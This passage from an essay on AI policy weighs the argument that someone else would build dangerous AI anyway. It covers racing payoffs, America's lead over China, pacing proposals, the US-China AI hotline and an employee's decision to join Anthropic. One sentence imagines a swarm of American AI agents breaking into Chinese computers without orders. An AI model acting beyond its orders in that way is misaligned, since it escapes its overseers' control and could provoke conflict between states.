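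They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on those numbers it is still the safer choice. Racing and restraint are now equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival has a 70% chance of holding back if the country does, but only a 20% chance if the country races. Restraint then has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and racing has one of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. The replaceability defence describes that case, so their argument challenges only the defence's first premise.

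An agreement would also have to survive cheating. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but better algorithms and chips will gradually let developers do more with smaller ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing a deal between major powers. They also examine a proposal that states should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Such threats could slow a race for a while, but if cyberattacks stopped working, states would be left threatening to bomb data centres, and a mistaken strike could start a war.

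Training an AI is also less visible than the test explosions on which Fermi and Rabi's pledge relied. The options premise is therefore strongest between governments that do not trust each other, and weakest where evaluators can work inside AI companies, as they have begun to do in America.

### The lead over China

American companies most often name China as the rival they cannot ignore. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a summary of its policy paper, says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which could use AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. In September Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". The lead therefore limits how much slowing he will accept, and a lead of a few months is shorter than the extra year or two he had in mind.

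Suppose America is four months ahead and halves its pace, while China keeps its own. China catches up after eight months, and slowing down has given America only four extra months for safety work. If China's pace instead drops to 70% of its earlier rate because it has less to copy, catching up takes 20 months and America gains ten. The time America can gain therefore depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones. That reliance weakens the replacement premise and also lets America slow down for longer before it loses its lead.

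Parrack thinks the few months matter less than computing power, where he puts America's advantage at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, the American company could slow its research by nearly half and still match the Chinese company's pace. He adds that rushing loses time too. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

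Parrack considers a weakness in the nine-to-one figure, which is that it combines the computers of competing American companies, while China might pool its own. The advantage would also shrink if export controls on chips failed. Even so, the estimate undermines any claim that America has no room to slow down.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that the lead can provide nearly enough time. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that getting that much time requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that America was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China was determined to race.

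His group's forecasts also suggest that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. By contrast, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for every company would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The forecasts are uncertain, but the gap between them is a good argument for seeking a common rule.

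Some critics doubt the danger of coming second. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about a Chinese lead. A slightly better model does not by itself bring military domination, because factories, energy, alliances and skilled workers matter too. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

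It is also unclear whether China is in the race Americans describe. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warned that America could provoke it into doing so. A government that wants useful AI is not necessarily racing for world domination, even if its companies are competing to build better models. The physicists who feared a German bomb in 1944 were also competing with a programme whose aims differed from what they imagined. Such a difference would be easier to discover in China's case, because the American and Chinese governments are talking.

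At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The presidents finished their summit without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). As of 17 November the talks had not yet taken place, and according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

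The hotline does not limit what either country can build, so it is not a substitute for pacing. But if a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers without orders, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. The hotline also shows that the two governments can agree on something about AI, which makes it harder to claim that talking to China is pointless.

### An employee's decision

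In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI. He thought the technology Anthropic and its competitors were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and he did not think any company should be building superintelligence in present conditions. He joined because of the good he expected to do in the job, which is different from arguing that somebody else would take it if he didn't.

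That makes Carlsmith's position stronger than that of George, the chemist in Williams's example, whose job was to develop weapons. But work that makes Claude better behaved probably also makes it more popular, and so helps Anthropic pay for the next model. Carlsmith's reasons are good only if the safety benefit outweighs this side effect, and both are hard to measure.

In his own simple model of AI safety, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt, AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. Safety research extends that range, but developers have to be able to stop if capabilities are about to go beyond it. An employee who joins to make AI safer therefore relies partly on the company's willingness to stop, and should find out what it would do if its rivals kept going.

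The AI race gives the defence a stronger replacement premise than most earlier industries had, at least for a single American company. It does not do the same for the other premises:

| | Would someone else do it? | Would the result be as harmful, as soon? | Who would suffer? | What else could the agent do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Napalm** | Yes in 1969, but nobody else was making it in 1967 | Probably, after a few months at most | People in the war zone | Demand stricter rules on its use |
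| **Fighter aircraft** | Perhaps, but there are few makers | Often later and at greater expense to the buyer | Mostly people in other countries | Suspend sales jointly or veto a partner's |
| **Oil** | In part: others replace about 40% to 80% | Much the same per barrel | People everywhere, gradually | Support laws that bind all producers |
| **Atomic and hydrogen bombs** | Germany did not, but the Soviet Union did | Later, partly in response, and in addition to American bombs | The enemy, and possibly both sides | Propose a pledge and watch for tests |
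| **Frontier AI** | Yes, within months for one American company; more slowly for all of them | Not if each developer adds its own risk; perhaps if only the first matters | Possibly everyone, including the developers | Seek common rules among a few companies, and talks with China |
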